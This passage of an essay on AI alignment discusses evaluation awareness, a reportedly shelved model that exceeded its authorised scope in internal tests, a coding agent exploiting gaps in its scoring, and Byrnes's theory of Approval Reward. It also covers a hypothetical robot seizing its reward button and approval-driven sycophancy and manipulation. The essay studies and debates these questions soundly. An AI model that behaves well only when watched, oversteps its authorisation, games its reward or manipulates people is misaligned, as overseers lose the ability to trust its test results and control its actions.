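Yudkowsky's ranking depended on readable code, but language models don't have explicit goals that a developer can look up. Their knowledge and tendencies are spread across billions of numerical settings. Researchers can find patterns of internal activity associated with traits such as sycophancy, but these patterns reveal much less than a list of goals would. Concealment is therefore a harder problem in these models than it would have been in a young OpenCog.

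Wrong categories now seem less of a problem than they did in 2012. Before anyone rates its answers, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including much that a teacher would think too obvious to mention. It can write differently to a widow and a solicitor without being given a definition of either. This supports Hibbard's comparison with language, but it doesn't answer Muehlhauser's objection about motivation. Human writing also offers less guidance on cases people have seldom discussed.

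Training on approval can also mislead a model about a concept it already has. Meta's chatbot had learned from text what a goodbye was, but training on users' heart reactions misled it about when users wanted one.

A system can behave differently outside training only if something about its situation is different, and recognising a test is one way to detect that difference. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that a task is a test) rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. Such an increase makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use.

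But a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, just as a child who spots a trick question may still answer honestly. To find out whether it does, researchers need to compare its behaviour on the same task when it thinks it is being tested and when it doesn't. They also can't tell from a single training run how common such increases are.

In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do. The tests caught unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's training hadn't reliably prevented, but it's unclear which of Armstrong's outcomes this was. The model might have misunderstood what counted as authorised, or it might have understood the limit and exceeded it anyway. The model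 also failed OpenAI's tests, whereas Armstrong was most worried about systems that would pass.

### Approval Reward

Even with a perfect childhood, a machine might lack whatever makes a child respond to one. Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 2*, suggests that the missing part is Approval Reward, the innate drive he believes is behind human pride. He thinks it comes from small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that it works roughly as follows.

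1. Alice is with her friend Zoe, and each is paying attention to the other. If Zoe seems pleased with her, Alice's brain produces a reward, and if Zoe seems displeased, it produces a penalty. Both are stronger if Alice likes Zoe and if the encounter matters to her.
2. The brain's reward system reacts to thoughts as well as events. Alice can therefore get a fainter version of the reward by imagining what Zoe would think.
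3. Imagining this is quick and always possible, so it becomes a habit. Alice may hardly notice that she is doing it.
4. When Alice thinks about herself, she tends to see herself as others would. She comes to want the qualities that her friends and idols admire.

The third step produces what people call pride. Byrnes guesses that a typical person may go through these steps 10,000 times a day. If each imagined reaction were only a thousandth as rewarding as a real compliment, the total would still equal ten compliments a day. Nobody has measured either number, but a faint reward repeated this often could have a large effect.

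The same drive may make Alice proud of wearing baggy jeans if her friends like them, or of telling the truth if her friends admire honesty. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds, so parents can't count on being the people whose approval matters.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes uses the same idea to explain long-term plans. An 18-year-old who wants to become a doctor in 15 years takes a chemistry class now. Ordinary reinforcement learning would need an extreme discount factor to explain this. With one choice a day, the factor would have to be about 0.99987 for a reward 15 years away to keep half its value. She has also never been a doctor, so she can't have learned from that reward. Byrnes thinks she takes the class mainly because she already feels proud of being on the way. The training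 method MONA similarly rewards an agent for each step its overseer approves of, without counting later rewards.

### When nobody is watching

Suppose Alice would gain b by breaking a rule. There is a probability p that someone finds out, which would cost her L, and imagining her friends' disapproval costs her c. She breaks the rule if

b > pL + c

Suppose b is 2 and L is 10. Without the imagined disapproval, she breaks the rule whenever the risk of discovery is below 20%. If c is 1.5, she breaks it only when the risk is below 5%, and if c is more than 2, she never does. These values are invented, and Byrnes says only that c is probably above zero, at least in the short term, and that it may be very small.

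He thinks Alice's discomfort persists because her situation resembles earlier ones in which somebody caught her. Knowing that she is safe doesn't immediately remove the discomfort, just as someone sitting on a box with a giant spider inside may stay nervous even though the spider can't get out.

A trainer might hope to produce the same pride in a robot by secretly pressing a reward button whenever she notices it following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want people to notice it following rules, which gives it no reason to follow them when no one would notice. If the robot can see the button, he expects it to want the button pressed and eventually to seize the button.

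The trainer uses the button to reward behaviour she can see, while Approval Reward in Alice's brain also responds to Alice's thoughts, so a plan to deceive Zoe can feel bad before Alice has done anything. Byrnes calls reward that depends only on outward behaviour "behaviorist", and says that nearly all reinforcement learning research uses it.

One reader described RLHF as basically pure Approval Reward training and said that overdoing it can cause sycophancy. Byrnes more or less agreed. But the usual form of RLHF is closer to the button, because the reward model scores a finished answer rather than rewarding the assistant for imagining what the user would think of it.

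Byrnes's prediction about the button concerns robots that can plan much better than those trained with buttons so far. For example, the TurtleBot that learned to follow a ball had no way to seize its trainer's controller. The coding agent Composer's invalid tool calls are milder evidence, since they exploited a gap in what its developers scored, but they don't show that it wanted to deceive anyone.

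Byrnes also blames Approval Reward for sycophancy, credit-seeking, blame avoidance and some lying, because people want others to be pleased with them. It may fail when someone sees the other person as an enemy or unimportant, ignores them, or misreads their reaction. People who dislike disapproval have a reason to create these situations. They may drop friends who criticise them, and powerful people can surround themselves with flatterers.

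### Objections to the theory

One reader accepted that Approval Reward could make people follow rules but doubted that it could explain why they punish others for breaking them. Punishing a liar wins approval only if people already take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty, and they couldn't have learned to see it that way before people started punishing each other.

Byrnes answered with an example in which Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's preference makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice gets angry with her. Everyone sees many such quarrels and learns that people get angry at what they think is bad. After that, a person can show that she values honesty by getting angry at a liar. The reader found this plausible but wanted to know how we come to feel that someone is a friend or an enemy, which Byrnes hasn't worked out.

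A more serious objection is that the theory may explain too much. Byrnes says people save for a car largely because they feel proud of saving. Another reader thought an idea flexible enough to cover this could cover almost anything, and couldn't see what it predicted that other explanations wouldn't. Someone else replied that scientists already accept that approval motivates people, and that the open question is how much and how often. That reply defends the general idea, but not the claim that approval explains most of what people do. An experiment could test that claim by checking whether people save less when they can't tell anyone about it or imagine anyone admiring them, although it would be very hard to stop them from imagining it.

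One reader reported tampering with the drive in themselves by replacing the people whose approval they imagined with a fictional character of their own choosing. They said they then began to feel proud of selfish acts, and the deaths of loved ones hardly affected them. This is one person's account of their own mind, but it suggests one way a machine with Approval Reward could go wrong. If it could choose whose approval to imagine, it could choose someone who approved of whatever it already wanted.

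A machine might also not care what people think. Another reader pointed out that people know birds have preferences but don't seek birds' approval when choosing lunch. A machine much more capable than people might treat them the same way and value only the approval of other machines. Designers would have to make sure the machine valued human approval, which is a separate problem from building the drive for approval.

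### Byrnes's doubts about building it into AI

Byrnes says his main point is that people who disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe often disagree about whether future AI will have something like Approval Reward. He doesn't claim that adding it would solve the problem. When a reader worried that an AI might find clever ways to fool people into approving, he replied that he didn't know whether the drive would work in AGI, and that he had strong concerns but no proof that it couldn't.

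Byrnes's expectations depend on the type of AI. Language models learn by imitating people, so they already show some behaviour typical of Approval Reward. Optimists find this reassuring, while pessimists think the behaviour is fake or fragile and will break down as models become more capable. Byrnes doesn't take a side, because he doesn't expect language models to develop into AGI. This limits how far his theory applies to chat assistants, the systems that developers now train most heavily on approval.

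He expects AGI to come from reinforcement learning agents that work more like brains, and thinks these will have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the reward function. Nobody knows how to do that, because scientists haven't worked out in detail how Approval Reward works in people, and an AI wouldn't grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society. Even if it were possible and a good idea, competition between developers could hinder it.

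Leaving out the unpleasant parts of human nature could cause problems. *Social drives 2* considers an AI that always sees people as friends, so that it never enjoys their suffering. Byrnes thinks people understand others' feelings partly by briefly simulating them, so an AI incapable of spite might misunderstand someone who felt it. He suggests that the AI may need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

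Approval Reward could also bring back the incentive to manipulate people. Byrnes notes that it produces both pride in the present and a wish to impress real people in the future. An agent with that wish has a reason to plan for approval, which designers of approval-directed agents try to avoid.

### Whether the response to approval is innate

If children respond to approval because of something they are born with, a developer has to supply a substitute for it. But if children learn this response mostly from other people, a machine that can learn in the relevant ways might acquire it too.

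Several readers of Armstrong's post argued for an innate basis. One pointed out that a monkey or a dog raised like a child doesn't turn out like one. Another said that sociopaths don't reliably adopt other people's values, even though their brains are very similar to everyone else's. The comparison with animals shows that children bring something of their own to their upbringing, but it could be general intelligence or language rather than a drive for approval.

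Sociopathy is more specific evidence, because many sociopaths are intelligent and can talk fluently about right and wrong. Byrnes suspects that they have unusually low physiological arousal, which weakens Approval Reward while leaving drives such as hunger intact. But low arousal could affect how people learn from others in many ways, so this doesn't show that the brain has a separate mechanism for approval. He also concludes from heritability studies that personality differences within a culture come mostly from differences in innate drives. Those studies measure differences between people, so they can't show which mechanisms nearly everyone shares.

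Scientists have identified one group of neurons that is active when an animal is hungry and another that is active when it is full. Byrnes proposes a similar pair of groups for friends and enemies, but says that, as far as he knows, nobody has found these neurons.

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes (2023) challenges the standard view that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for social rules. She argues that the evidence better supports an account based on cultural evolution, which focuses on how people comply with norms, enforce them and comment on them. If she is right, children may learn from other people much of what the standard view attributes to their genes.

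This would help the case for raising a machine, but less than it seems to. A child who learns to care about norms from other people still starts with human emotions and a body that needs care. Goertzel and Pitt trace human empathy partly to infants' physical contact with their parents and to the way people's breathing synchronizes. OpenCog would have had neither, which is one reason they recommended giving it explicit, fairly stable goals instead of copying human motivation.
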